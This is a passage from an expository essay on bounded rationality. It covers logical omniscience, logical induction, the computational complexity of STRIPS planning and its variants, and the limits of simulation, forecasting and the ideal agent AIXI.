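- **Weak test:** the system avoids infeasible omniscience weakly if there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid knowledge claim of length n, the sentence F has a proof of size at most P(n).
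- **Strong test:** the system avoids infeasible omniscience strongly if there is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a proof of F from any valid knowledge claim about F.

A system that fails these tests is omniscient in the objectionable sense, because it describes an agent as knowing things she could not feasibly prove.

In ordinary epistemic logic, the claim that the agent knows F is only one symbol longer than F. A system for this logic that passed the weak test would therefore have a polynomial-length proof of every valid propositional formula, which is possible only if NP equals coNP. One that passed the strong test would find these proofs in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Most theorists believe that neither equality holds, in which case ordinary epistemic logic fails both tests.

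*Justification logics* do better because a knowledge claim in them must include a reason. The claim has the form "t is a justification for F", where t records how F follows from the axioms. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, show that such agents are not omniscient, because an algorithm can use t as an outline to rebuild a proof quickly. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but claiming to know it in such a logic would require a justification long enough to guide a proof.

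We can use these tests to judge which ways of describing knowledge are realistic, but not to work out what Maya knows about 1591. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having an efficient method for answering a whole family of questions, as when we say that somebody knows Spanish or the rules of bridge. He applies this idea to a puzzle of Stalnaker's. "Does 43 × 37 equal 1591?" and "What are the prime factors of 1591?" seem to have answers with the same content, but most people find the multiplication much easier. Aaronson's explanation is that the questions belong to different families. People learn a fast method for multiplying any two numbers at school, but they have no equally fast method for factoring. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number that was the product of two primes. Nobody found the primes until 1994, when about 600 volunteers shared the work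 among their computers.

Agents can combine efficient methods freely without becoming omniscient. Cobham showed in 1965 that the functions computable in polynomial time are exactly those that can be built from simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, with a few rules for combining them.

But a single question belongs to many families. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is prime, but they can see at once that 432,150 is not, because it ends in 0. So whether someone knows the answer depends on whether she notices the 0, and we still need a theory of noticing. Another difficulty is that perfect chess on an ordinary board counts as efficient in the theory's sense, even though it takes roughly 10⁶⁰ steps, because that number is fixed. Aaronson replies that growth rates are usually a good guide in practice, but he doesn't think complexity theory has come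 close to solving the problem of omniscience.

### Logical induction

Maya's probability for 1591 changed as she did more arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a general theory of how an agent's probabilities should improve as it reasons.

The theory describes a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 34 cents represents a probability of 0.34. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the market sets prices for a finite number of sentences. The traders are polynomial-time programs that compute how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices.

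A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum but its possible gains grow without limit. A loss or gain is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true or false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

Suppose a fast program can generate an endless series of theorems, each of which takes a very long time to prove. If the market kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying them and collect a dollar when each one was proved. No trader can exploit the market, so the prices must approach a dollar for later theorems in the series, even long before those theorems are proved.

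The criterion also covers questions where no fast program can find a pattern. For example, some digits of pi are so remote that nobody has time to compute them. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no fast program can predict which, the price of a sentence stating that a given digit is a 7 approaches ten cents. Over time, the price of each sentence converges, and the final prices obey the axioms of probability, so the market is logically omniscient only in the limit.

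Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for setting the prices. Each day, it adds another trader to a fund, caps how much each trader can lose, and looks for prices at which the fund can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change.

Finding these prices takes an enormous amount of computation. The algorithm searches through possible price lists by brute force, and it checks the caps against a full truth table for the sentences involved. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If we replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still satisfy the criterion. Logical induction therefore shows that bounded reasoners can have a coherent ideal that doesn't require omniscience, but Maya can't use it to decide what to believe about 1591 today.

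In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, such as whether to bet on remote digits of pi. Efficient programs, called hypotheses, recommend options and predict their rewards. To be rational, the agent must not keep overestimating its rewards on average. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects from its own choices, and may dismiss the hypothesis only if the actual rewards fall short of those predictions.

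Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such an agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits at its average payoff. It can do this without assigning a probability to any mathematical sentence. The theory also applies to games where other players predict what the agent will do. Assuming omniscience in these games can lead to contradictions. But like logical induction, the theory guarantees good results only in the long run.

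### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Someone could accept that Maya can't be omniscient and still think that rationality requires omniscience. On this view, her limits excuse her for falling short of the standard but don't change it.

Many philosophers hold that no one ought to do what they can't do. If a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, perhaps Beth ought to phone for help, but she has no duty to lift the truck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Thagard applied this principle to reasoning in 1982, arguing that we should not demand inferences beyond general human psychological abilities.

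Richard Feldman and Earl Conee disagreed in 1985. Suppose Belinda has strong evidence that her son committed a crime, but finds it so disturbing that she can't assess it properly. Her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also point out that teachers can set a standard for an A that most students can't reach. This analogy is weaker, because an A that no student could get would be a silly standard, and no human can be logically omniscient.

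Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires logical omniscience, and that our everyday judgements about who is rational support this. Suppose Maya makes a slip when she divides by 37 and concludes that 1591 is prime. She may have been as careful as anyone could expect, so we would excuse her. But we would still think that the rules of arithmetic gave her conclusive reason to believe that 1591 is not prime. If the standard depended on what each person could manage, we could not criticise a wrong answer in this way when it came from someone bad at arithmetic.

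The best argument for changing the standard is that getting closer to omniscience does not always make somebody more rational. Suppose Leo has done no arithmetic but is certain that 1591 is not prime because he dislikes the number. An omniscient agent would be just as certain. Maya, with her 0.34, is not, but she is reasoning better than Leo. A defender of omniscience can reply that rationality also requires believing something for the right reason. That explains what is wrong with Leo's belief, but Maya can't use it to decide how to bet before she has found the factors.

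Trying harder to be omniscient would not necessarily help Maya either. As Cherniak argued, people often have better things to do than make all their beliefs consistent. Anybody who tried would have no time for anything else. We can use omniscience as a standard to judge whether Maya's final answer is right, but it doesn't help us decide whether she should keep dividing, because an omniscient agent never has to decide how long to think.

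## How hard is it to find a plan when the model of the world is exact?

Maya had to find out something about a number, but people more often reason to decide what to do. Planning is hard even for somebody who has no doubts about the facts. Even if the courier knows where every parcel is and exactly what each of his actions will do, he still has to find a sequence of actions that gets the parcels delivered.

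The usual way to write down such a problem comes from STRIPS, a program that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 to plan for a robot named Shakey, as Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, recount. A STRIPS problem has four parts:

- **Facts:** statements that are either true or false at any moment.
- **Actions:** each has *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay as they were.
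- **Start:** a list of the facts that are true at the beginning.
- **Goal:** the facts that must be true or false at the end.

Suppose the courier's van is at a customer's house, but he has left her parcel at the depot. Five facts can be true or false: the van is at the depot, the van is at the house, the parcel is at the depot, the parcel is in the van, and the parcel is at the house. At the start, only the second and third are true, and the goal is to make the fifth true. The courier has six possible actions.

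| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to depot | van at house | van at depot | van at house |
| Drive to house | van at depot | van at house | van at depot |
| Load at depot | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van | parcel at depot |
| Load at house | van at house, parcel at house | parcel in van | parcel at house |
| Unload at depot | van at depot, parcel in van | parcel at depot | parcel in van |
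| Unload at house | van at house, parcel in van | parcel at house | parcel in van |

The shortest plan is to drive to the depot, load, drive to the house and unload.

A *state* assigns true or false to every fact. As with the rows of a truth table, n facts give 2ⁿ states, so the five facts here give 2⁵ = 32. The courier can reach only six of them, because the van is always in exactly one of two positions and the parcel in exactly one of three.

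The number of states still grows when we rule out the impossible ones. Describing a problem with forty parcels, forty addresses and a depot takes 1,721 facts and 4,920 actions, which a computer can easily store. But the van can be in any of 41 places, and each parcel can be in any of those places or in the van, so there are 41 × 42⁴⁰ reachable states, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁶.

If states are towns on a map and actions are one-way roads between them, a plan is a route from the start to a town where the goal is true. Finding the shortest route is easy on an ordinary map, because Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method takes time polynomial in the number of towns. A planning problem, however, lists only the facts and actions, and the map they describe is exponentially larger than that list. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, assumes that a computer can generate ten million states a second.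 At that speed, generating all the states for 100 facts would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years.

Even the list of actions can be long. Aiello and Georgievski consider a transport company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. There are 45 million ways to load some container onto some truck at some location.

### Plans that are too long to write down

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, n discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. We have to move the tower to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one.

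At some point we have to move the largest disc. All the other discs must then be on the third peg, since they can't be on top of it or on the peg it is moving to. So we have to move the n − 1 smaller discs to the third peg, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller discs back on top of it. Each additional disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and n discs take 2ⁿ − 1.

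In STRIPS, we can describe the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three facts and six actions per disc. For 64 discs, this gives 192 facts and 384 actions, but the shortest plan has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, which would take 585 billion years at one move a second. No planner could write out that plan, just as no prover restricted to resolution could write out a proof of a large pigeonhole formula.

Listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes exponential time, but the puzzle is not difficult. We know without any search that a plan exists, and we can work out every move from the same reasoning that gives the number of moves.

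A shortest plan for n facts has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, because a longer plan would pass through some state twice and we could cut out the steps in between. A row of switches can reach this limit. Suppose we can flip the first switch at any time, but can flip any other switch only if the one before it is on and all the earlier ones are off. All the switches start off, and we want only the last one on. With three switches, we have to flip them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, which takes seven steps and passes through all eight states.

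Each of these actions changes only one fact, and we can always undo it by flipping the same switch again. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2003) gives another problem with both properties, and its shortest plan is exponentially long. So even the shortest plan can be very long when every action changes only one fact and can be undone.

### Why planning is PSPACE-complete

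Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. This holds for any planning method.

The first part of Bylander's proof shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists, even though the plan may be exponentially long. We can do this without ever writing the plan down. Suppose we want to know whether we can get from one state to another in at most 1,024 steps. We try every state as a possible halfway point, checking whether we can reach it in at most 512 steps and get from there to the end in at most 512 more. We do each of these checks the same way, with its own halfway points, until only single steps are left. After checking the first half of a route, we can reuse the same memory for the second half.

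With twenty facts, a shortest plan has at most about a million steps, so twenty halvings are enough. At any moment we need to remember only a few states for each halving. But at each halving we try about a million halfway points and check two routes for each, so we may have to check single steps as many as 2⁴²⁰ times. A problem can therefore be in PSPACE even though the method that saves memory would take far too long to be practical.

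In the second half of the proof, Bylander turned any computation with polynomial memory into a planning problem. He used Turing's simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a strip of squares, each holding one symbol. The head has a small number of internal settings. Its current setting and the symbol below it determine what it writes, which way it moves, and its next setting.

Some facts in the planning problem give the symbol on each square, and others give the head's position and setting. Each combination of square, setting and symbol has three actions. The first marks which of the machine's rules applies, the second changes the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is a fact that becomes true only if the machine accepts its input.

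A planner has no real choices in this problem, because it can make progress only by carrying out the machine's next step. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a fast way to decide whether plans exist would also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. The translation is compact. A machine with 100 squares, three symbols and ten settings needs 4,301 facts and about 9,000 actions, but the machine could run for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps before it had to repeat itself.

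### Which restrictions make planning easier?

Each action in this proof needs at most two preconditions and two effects, so planning can be hard even when the actions are simple. Bylander suspected that it would become easier if actions had only one effect and a fixed number of preconditions. Anders Jonsson and colleagues showed in 2014 that planning is still PSPACE-complete when each action has one effect and two preconditions.

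The exact complexity of planning is unknown when each action has one precondition and one effect. The problem is NP-hard, and it would be in NP if the length of its shortest plans grew only polynomially with the number of facts. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a satisfiability solver to show that, with six facts, a shortest plan can have at most 39 steps, well below the 63 needed to visit every state. The computation took two weeks, and six facts are too few to establish how plan length grows.

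It helps much more if actions can only make facts true, never false. Each useful step then adds at least one fact, so a problem with n facts never needs more than n steps. A plan that short can be checked in polynomial time, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

The problem is still NP-complete, because some actions may require a fact to be false, and making that fact true rules them out permanently. We can use this to write the satisfiability problem as a planning problem. For each variable p, one action chooses "p is true", but only if we have not chosen "p is false", and another does the reverse. Further actions mark a demand as met once we have chosen a value that meets it. The goal is to meet all the demands.

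If we also forbid preconditions that require something to be false, no action can prevent another. We can then use the method for Horn clauses, with actions in place of rules, to determine in polynomial time whether we can reach the goal.

Bylander found that planning can also be easy when actions do undo things, as long as each action has only one effect and its preconditions only require facts to be true. The planner can first make true everything that might be useful, and only then make false whatever the goal requires to be false. One example is a slightly modified version of a standard puzzle about rearranging towers of blocks, where we can put every block on the table and then build the new towers from the bottom up.

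These restrictions rule out most of the problems people care about. Delivering a parcel breaks them, because loading it both puts it in the van and removes it from the depot. Restricting how facts depend on one another may be more realistic. In a spacecraft's engine, for example, a command usually changes one component, such as a valve, but whether it works depends on other components. Brafman and Domshlak draw an arrow from one component to another if the first affects whether we can change the second.

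If the arrows form a tree when we ignore their directions, and only a limited number point to any one component, a planner can find a plan in polynomial time. If we require only that there is at most one path along the arrows from any component to another, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. If we rule out only cycles, plans can be exponentially long. The row of switches has no cycles, because all its arrows lead from earlier switches to later ones.

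### What makes real planning problems harder

The courier's problem is unrealistically simple because he can take as long as he likes, his actions always work, he can see everything that matters, and nobody else is involved. The table shows what happens when we change these assumptions. A *compact* description represents states by facts, as STRIPS does, while a *listed* one names every state separately. NEXP is like NP except that certificates may be exponentially long.

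| What we add | Description | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | compact | PSPACE-complete |
| A cap on the number of steps, polynomial in the size of the description | compact | NP-complete |
| A cap of any size | compact | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance | listed | polynomial time |
| Chance | compact | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chance, with polynomially many steps | compact | PSPACE-complete |
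| Chance and partial observation, with fewer steps than states | listed | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance and partial observation, with no limit on steps | listed | undecidable |
| Chance and several cooperating agents with private information, with fewer steps than states | listed | NEXP-complete |
| An opponent: chess with a scaled-up fifty-move rule, or Go limited to n² rounds | n-by-n board | PSPACE-complete |
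| An opponent: chess without a fifty-move rule, or Go under Japanese rules | n-by-n board | EXPTIME-complete |

**A cap on plan length** can make planning easier or harder. If the cap is small, any plan within it is short enough to be a certificate, so the problem drops from PSPACE to NP. If the cap can be any number, we can set it to 2ⁿ. Every solvable problem has a plan no longer than that, so planning with a cap is at least as hard as planning without one.

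Limiting the number of steps in a plan can make an easy problem hard. Anybody can rearrange towers of blocks by putting them all on the table first, but finding the plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists within a given limit is NP-complete even if each action requires only one fact to be true and makes only one fact true. This is hard because one intermediate step may help with several goals. Choosing the fewest such steps is like choosing the fewest shops that together sell everything on a shopping list.

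**Chance** means that a fixed list of actions may not be enough. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it is. If the mail room is two rooms away, the list "move, move, pick up the mail" fails 19% of the time. The robot does better with a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy can include "if you are not in the mail room yet, keep moving towards it".

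A problem of this kind is a *Markov decision process*. It specifies the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, regardless of what happened earlier. It also specifies rewards, or a goal to reach with high enough probability.

We can find the best policy by working backwards from the last action. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sandcastle. An attempt to build it succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. An attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. With one action left, the builder should try to build the castle, so her chance of success is 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without.

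Suppose she has two actions left and no moat. If she digs first, her chance is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. If she tries to build the castle first, and tries again if that fails, her chance is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. So she should not dig the moat. We can store this result, use it to work out her best action with three left, and so on.

The office robot can be in five places, the laboratory has five levels of tidiness, and four facts about mail and coffee can each be true or false, so there are 400 states. With seven actions, each stage of the backward calculation takes at most 7 × 400 × 400, or about 1.1 million, steps. In general, the time is polynomial in the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is also complete for P, so sharing the work among many processors is unlikely to speed it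 up very much.

However, ten more yes-or-no facts would give the robot 409,600 states, and each stage could take about a million times as long. For compact descriptions, Littman and colleagues report that deciding whether a good enough policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, and so provably intractable. A planner needs to find only one route when chance plays no part, and it can check the two halves separately, but when actions have chance outcomes it has to allow for every outcome of every action, so there is no single halfway point to try. If the plan can have only polynomially many steps, a planner can go through the outcomes one branch at a time, which takes only polynomial memory.

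**Partial observation** means the agent can't see which state it is in. Boutilier and colleagues' robot can't tell whether there is mail unless it is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it. There may still be mail if they detect nothing once, but probably not if they detect nothing three times in a row. So the best action can depend on everything the robot has observed so far. If it makes one yes-or-no observation after each action, a policy for thirty actions has to cover about 1.07 billion possible histories.

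Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this makes planning PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps, even when the description lists every state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no method can solve the problem without such a limit.

Their result builds on a construction that Condon and Richard Lipton published in 1989. Suppose an agent can't see anything, and its actions spell out, symbol by symbol, a record of a computer's run. The world checks the record at random places unknown to the agent. The agent's chance of success can be high enough only if the record is correct and the run ends. A planner that could tell whether a good enough plan exists could therefore tell whether the computer ever stops, which no method can do in general.

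**Several agents with private information** are harder to plan for than one, even if they all want the same thing. A single robot with poor sensors can go through its possible histories one branch at a time and choose the best action in each. If two robots see different things and can't share everything they see, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. So we can't choose an action for any one history without considering the other robot's whole policy.

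Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which makes it provably intractable. Their proof works like an interview with two decorators who say they have a design for tiling a huge floor, under rules about which tiles may be next to each other. We put them in separate rooms, tell each of them the position of one square, and ask which tile goes there. If the squares are the same, their answers must match. If the squares are neighbours, the rules must allow the two tiles to be next to each other.

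Neither decorator knows which square the other was given, so they can be certain of passing only if they have agreed on a valid design for the entire floor. A floor a million squares on each side takes seven digits to describe, but its design has a trillion tiles. Bernstein and colleagues turned this interview into a planning problem for two agents. A good enough plan exists exactly when a valid design exists, and deciding whether one exists was already known to be NEXP-complete.

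**An opponent** makes planning harder because a winning strategy must include an answer to every possible reply. The difficulty depends on how long the game can last. Chess players can claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move. If chess on an n-by-n board has a similar rule, with a limit that grows polynomially with n, the whole game has only polynomially many moves, because the number of possible captures and pawn moves is limited. James Storer showed in 1983 that deciding who can force a win in this version of chess is PSPACE-complete. The same problem is PSPACE-complete for Go limited to n² rounds, and the proof of its hardness goes back to David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser in 1980.

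Without a fifty-move rule, a game of n-by-n chess can last exponentially many moves. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that n-by-n chess without this rule is EXPTIME-complete. John Michael Robson proved in 1983 that n-by-n Go is also EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which forbid an immediate recapture that restores the previous position but allow longer cycles.

Some other versions of Go forbid players to recreate any earlier position. The legal moves then depend on the whole history of the game, so the current position alone doesn't determine who can win. Nobody knows exactly how hard these versions are.

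## Why can no real agent simulate every future before it acts?

No real agent can simulate everything that might follow from each option and then take the option with the best result. There are far too many futures to simulate, and planning is PSPACE-complete even with an exact model. Small measurement errors grow until the simulation no longer resembles the world. The agent would also have to simulate itself, because it is part of that world. The best-known mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every possibility can't be computed at all.

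### The number of futures

An agent that has b options at each step (the *branching factor*) and looks d steps ahead (the *horizon*) faces bᵈ possible sequences of choices. Somebody who chooses between two activities every ten minutes has 64 ways to spend an hour, but about 7.9 × 10²⁸ ways to spend a sixteen-hour day. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues give this growth as the reason psychologists look for the shortcuts people use.

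The most famous estimate of this kind comes from Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, so there are about 30 × 30, or roughly 10³, ways to play a move by White and a reply by Black. A typical game lasts about forty such pairs of moves, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ games. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This understates the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

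In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much computing the observable universe could have done. A physical system needs energy to change from one state to a clearly different one, and the more energy it has, the faster it can change. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter from which light could have reached us, and found that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. A computer made of all this matter, examining one chess game per operation, would need roughly the age of the universe to get through Shannon's list.

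The match between the two figures is a coincidence, and both are rough. Shannon counted only games of typical length. Since 2014 the rules have automatically ended games that go on too long, but Labelle estimates in *The longest possible chess game* that they still allow at least 10²⁹²⁴¹ different games.

However, a perfect player would not have to examine every game, because many games pass through the same position. Tromp estimated the figure in the title of *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by generating two million random positions and checking which could occur in a real game. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position, but dismissed it as unfeasible. If each entry fit on one silicon atom, the dictionary would weigh about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or 1/3,300 as much as the Moon. Nobody will build that, but it is well within Lloyd's limits.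 Shannon's 10¹²⁰ is therefore the number of futures to simulate if each is treated separately, and an agent can save a great deal of computation by recognizing when two futures reach the same position.

### How much does sampling help?

A poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Similarly, an agent whose actions have chance outcomes can try each action a few times in a simulator instead of considering every outcome. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a method called sparse sampling:

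1. From the current state, simulate each action C times and record the states that result.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the tree of states is H steps deep.
3. Work backwards from the end. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the C states it led to, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state is the value of its best action.
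4. Take the action with the highest value in the current state.

With k actions, the method takes on the order of (kC)ᴴ steps. This does not depend on the number of states in the world, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the horizon H.

Suppose there are two actions, no step earns a reward of more than 1, and a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay, so the total reward can't exceed 10. By the formulas that Kearns and colleagues give for C and H, guaranteeing a result within 1 of the best possible requires looking 79 steps ahead and sampling each action about 55 billion times at every state, which takes about 10⁸⁷² computational steps. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to its square root, which is still 10⁴³⁶. Smaller samples may work well in practice, but without the guarantee. *A Survey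 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the method is practical only when the agent looks a short way ahead or discounts later rewards fairly heavily.

However cleverly a planner uses a simulator, it will sometimes need exponentially many calls. Imagine a maze where we turn left or right thirty times, and only one of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) routes ends at a prize. We can't tell along the way whether we are getting closer, so we have to try one route after another, and on average we will try about half of them before we find the prize. Kearns and colleagues used a maze like this to prove that a planner that has only a simulator must sometimes call it on the order of 2ᴴ times to plan H steps ahead. Their proof does not assume that P differs from NP, because the difficulty comes from the planner's lack of information about where the prize is.

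Planning can be intractable even when the planner knows what form the answer takes. Suppose it can describe any action in any state by a list of numbers, and knows that the best total reward obtainable after that action is a weighted sum of those numbers. It then only has to find the weights. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this can still take exponentially many calls to the simulator when both the list and the horizon are long.

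The maze is so hard partly because its routes never meet again, as routes do in many physical problems. A driver who steers slightly left will be in almost the same place a second later as one who steers slightly right, so a planner can use the same sampled futures to judge both actions. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one shared set of states for each future step and evaluates each action by giving more weight to the states it is more likely to lead to.

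They prove that the computation this method needs can grow only polynomially with the horizon under two conditions. Roughly, the shared states must cover where each action is likely to lead, and the sampled actions must include some nearly as good as the best. The maze fails the first condition because a state on one route gives no information about any other route.

### How errors limit a forecast

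An agent with unlimited computing power would still need to know where to start its simulation. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, we can work out how far ahead it is possible to forecast:

1. After t days, an initial error e has grown to e × 2^(t/T).
2. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens when t = T × log₂(E/e).
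3. Measuring one more decimal digit divides e by 10, which adds T × log₂10, or about 3.3T, days.

So every further 3.3T days of forecast costs one more digit in the measurements.

Weather is the standard example. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and concluded that useful forecasts could extend to about two weeks. At that rate, measuring the weather to one more digit of precision would add more than sixteen days, so better instruments could extend the forecast indefinitely. But Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. More precise measurements leave errors only in the small features, so each new digit adds less time than the last. If the first digit added five days and each later digit added half as much as the one before, no number of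 digits could add more than ten days.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) notes that Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More complete models give similar or slightly longer limits on forecasting. For example, Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold reduction in current errors in the starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

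Vonich and Hakim doubt that two weeks is a firm limit for weather forecasts. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020, and adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts that they tuned over 32 days, some skill remained after a month. The adjustments were so fine that these longer runs needed numbers with about sixteen decimal digits instead of seven.

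But they could make these adjustments only because they already knew what the weather would be. Some of the adjustments probably also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim used the same starting states in a different model, the average error fell by at most 21%. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A closer match to past weather therefore does not show that the starting state was more accurate. The experiments make a strict two-week limit less certain, but nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in time to use them.

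An agent can still plan for a date beyond the forecast limit by using probabilities. Forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting states and average the results, which gives their forecasts some skill up to about 23 days ahead. Beyond that, a farmer can infer from the climate that frost is likely in January, but not which nights it will come.

### Can an agent simulate a world that contains it?

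Suppose a world consists of a computer and a room, each with 1,024 possible states. The world then has 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, possible states. The computer can't represent each of them differently, because it has only 1,024 states. If the laws of this world never turn two different states into the same one, there are also about a million possible futures, and the computer can't predict them all exactly. In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the states of a system that contains the observer.

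In physics, Lloyd similarly argues that an accurate simulation of the whole universe would need at least as many bits and operations as the universe itself has, and a computer that is only part of the universe has fewer.

Prediction can also fail because the prediction itself affects the outcome. Suppose a machine has to announce at noon whether a lamp will be on at one o'clock, and an engineer has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the machine announces. The machine will be wrong, however powerful it is. An agent that predicts its own choices can face the same problem if it tends to defy its predictions. In 2001 David Wolpert proved, by a related argument, that no physical computer can be guaranteed to process information faster than the universe does.

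These proofs rule out a model that is complete and always right, but they leave open one that is right about everything the agent cares about. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, although they live in the solar system, because their calculations have almost no effect on the Moon. A program can also contain a full description of itself, and Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to construct programs that can use their own text. Our universe plausibly has no shortcut that would let a small part of it predict the rest in detail, but nobody has proved this.

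Two agents that simulate each other have a further problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each want to go to the café where the other is going, and each decides by simulating the other's whole decision. Ana's calculation includes all of Ben's, and his includes all of hers, so each would have to take longer than the other. That is impossible, so neither calculation ever finishes. If Ben instead wants to avoid Ana, they can't both predict correctly by any method, because Ana would go wherever Ben went and Ben would go somewhere else.

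Agents that want to coordinate can escape the regress by simulating each other only some of the time. Caspar Oesterheld suggested in 2019 that an agent should sometimes cooperate without simulating anybody, and otherwise simulate the other agent and copy its choice. If Ana and Ben both do this, and each picks the café on the corner without simulating 5% of the time, the chain of simulations ends after twenty levels on average, and they both go to that café.

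### An ideal agent that nobody can build

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition of an agent, AIXI, that does not need to know what kind of world it is in. It assumes only that the world is *computable*, meaning that some program could take the agent's actions and produce its observations and rewards. AIXI chooses each action in three steps:

1. It finds every program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far.
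2. It gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.
3. It considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations up to its horizon, averages the programs' predictions by weight, and works backwards to the action with the highest expected reward.

The third step is exhaustive planning, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. The first step makes AIXI incomputable, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will ever produce the right observations, just as none can determine which programs stop.

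Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs at most l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per action. Each program recommends an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their reward. To choose each action, it runs those programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits for which such a proof exists.

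There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so AIXItl needs on the order of t × 2ˡ operations to choose each action. If l is 400, enough for only fifty characters of ordinary text, 2ˡ is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Even if every program ran for just one operation, choosing a single action could exceed Lloyd's limit on operations over the whole history of the universe.

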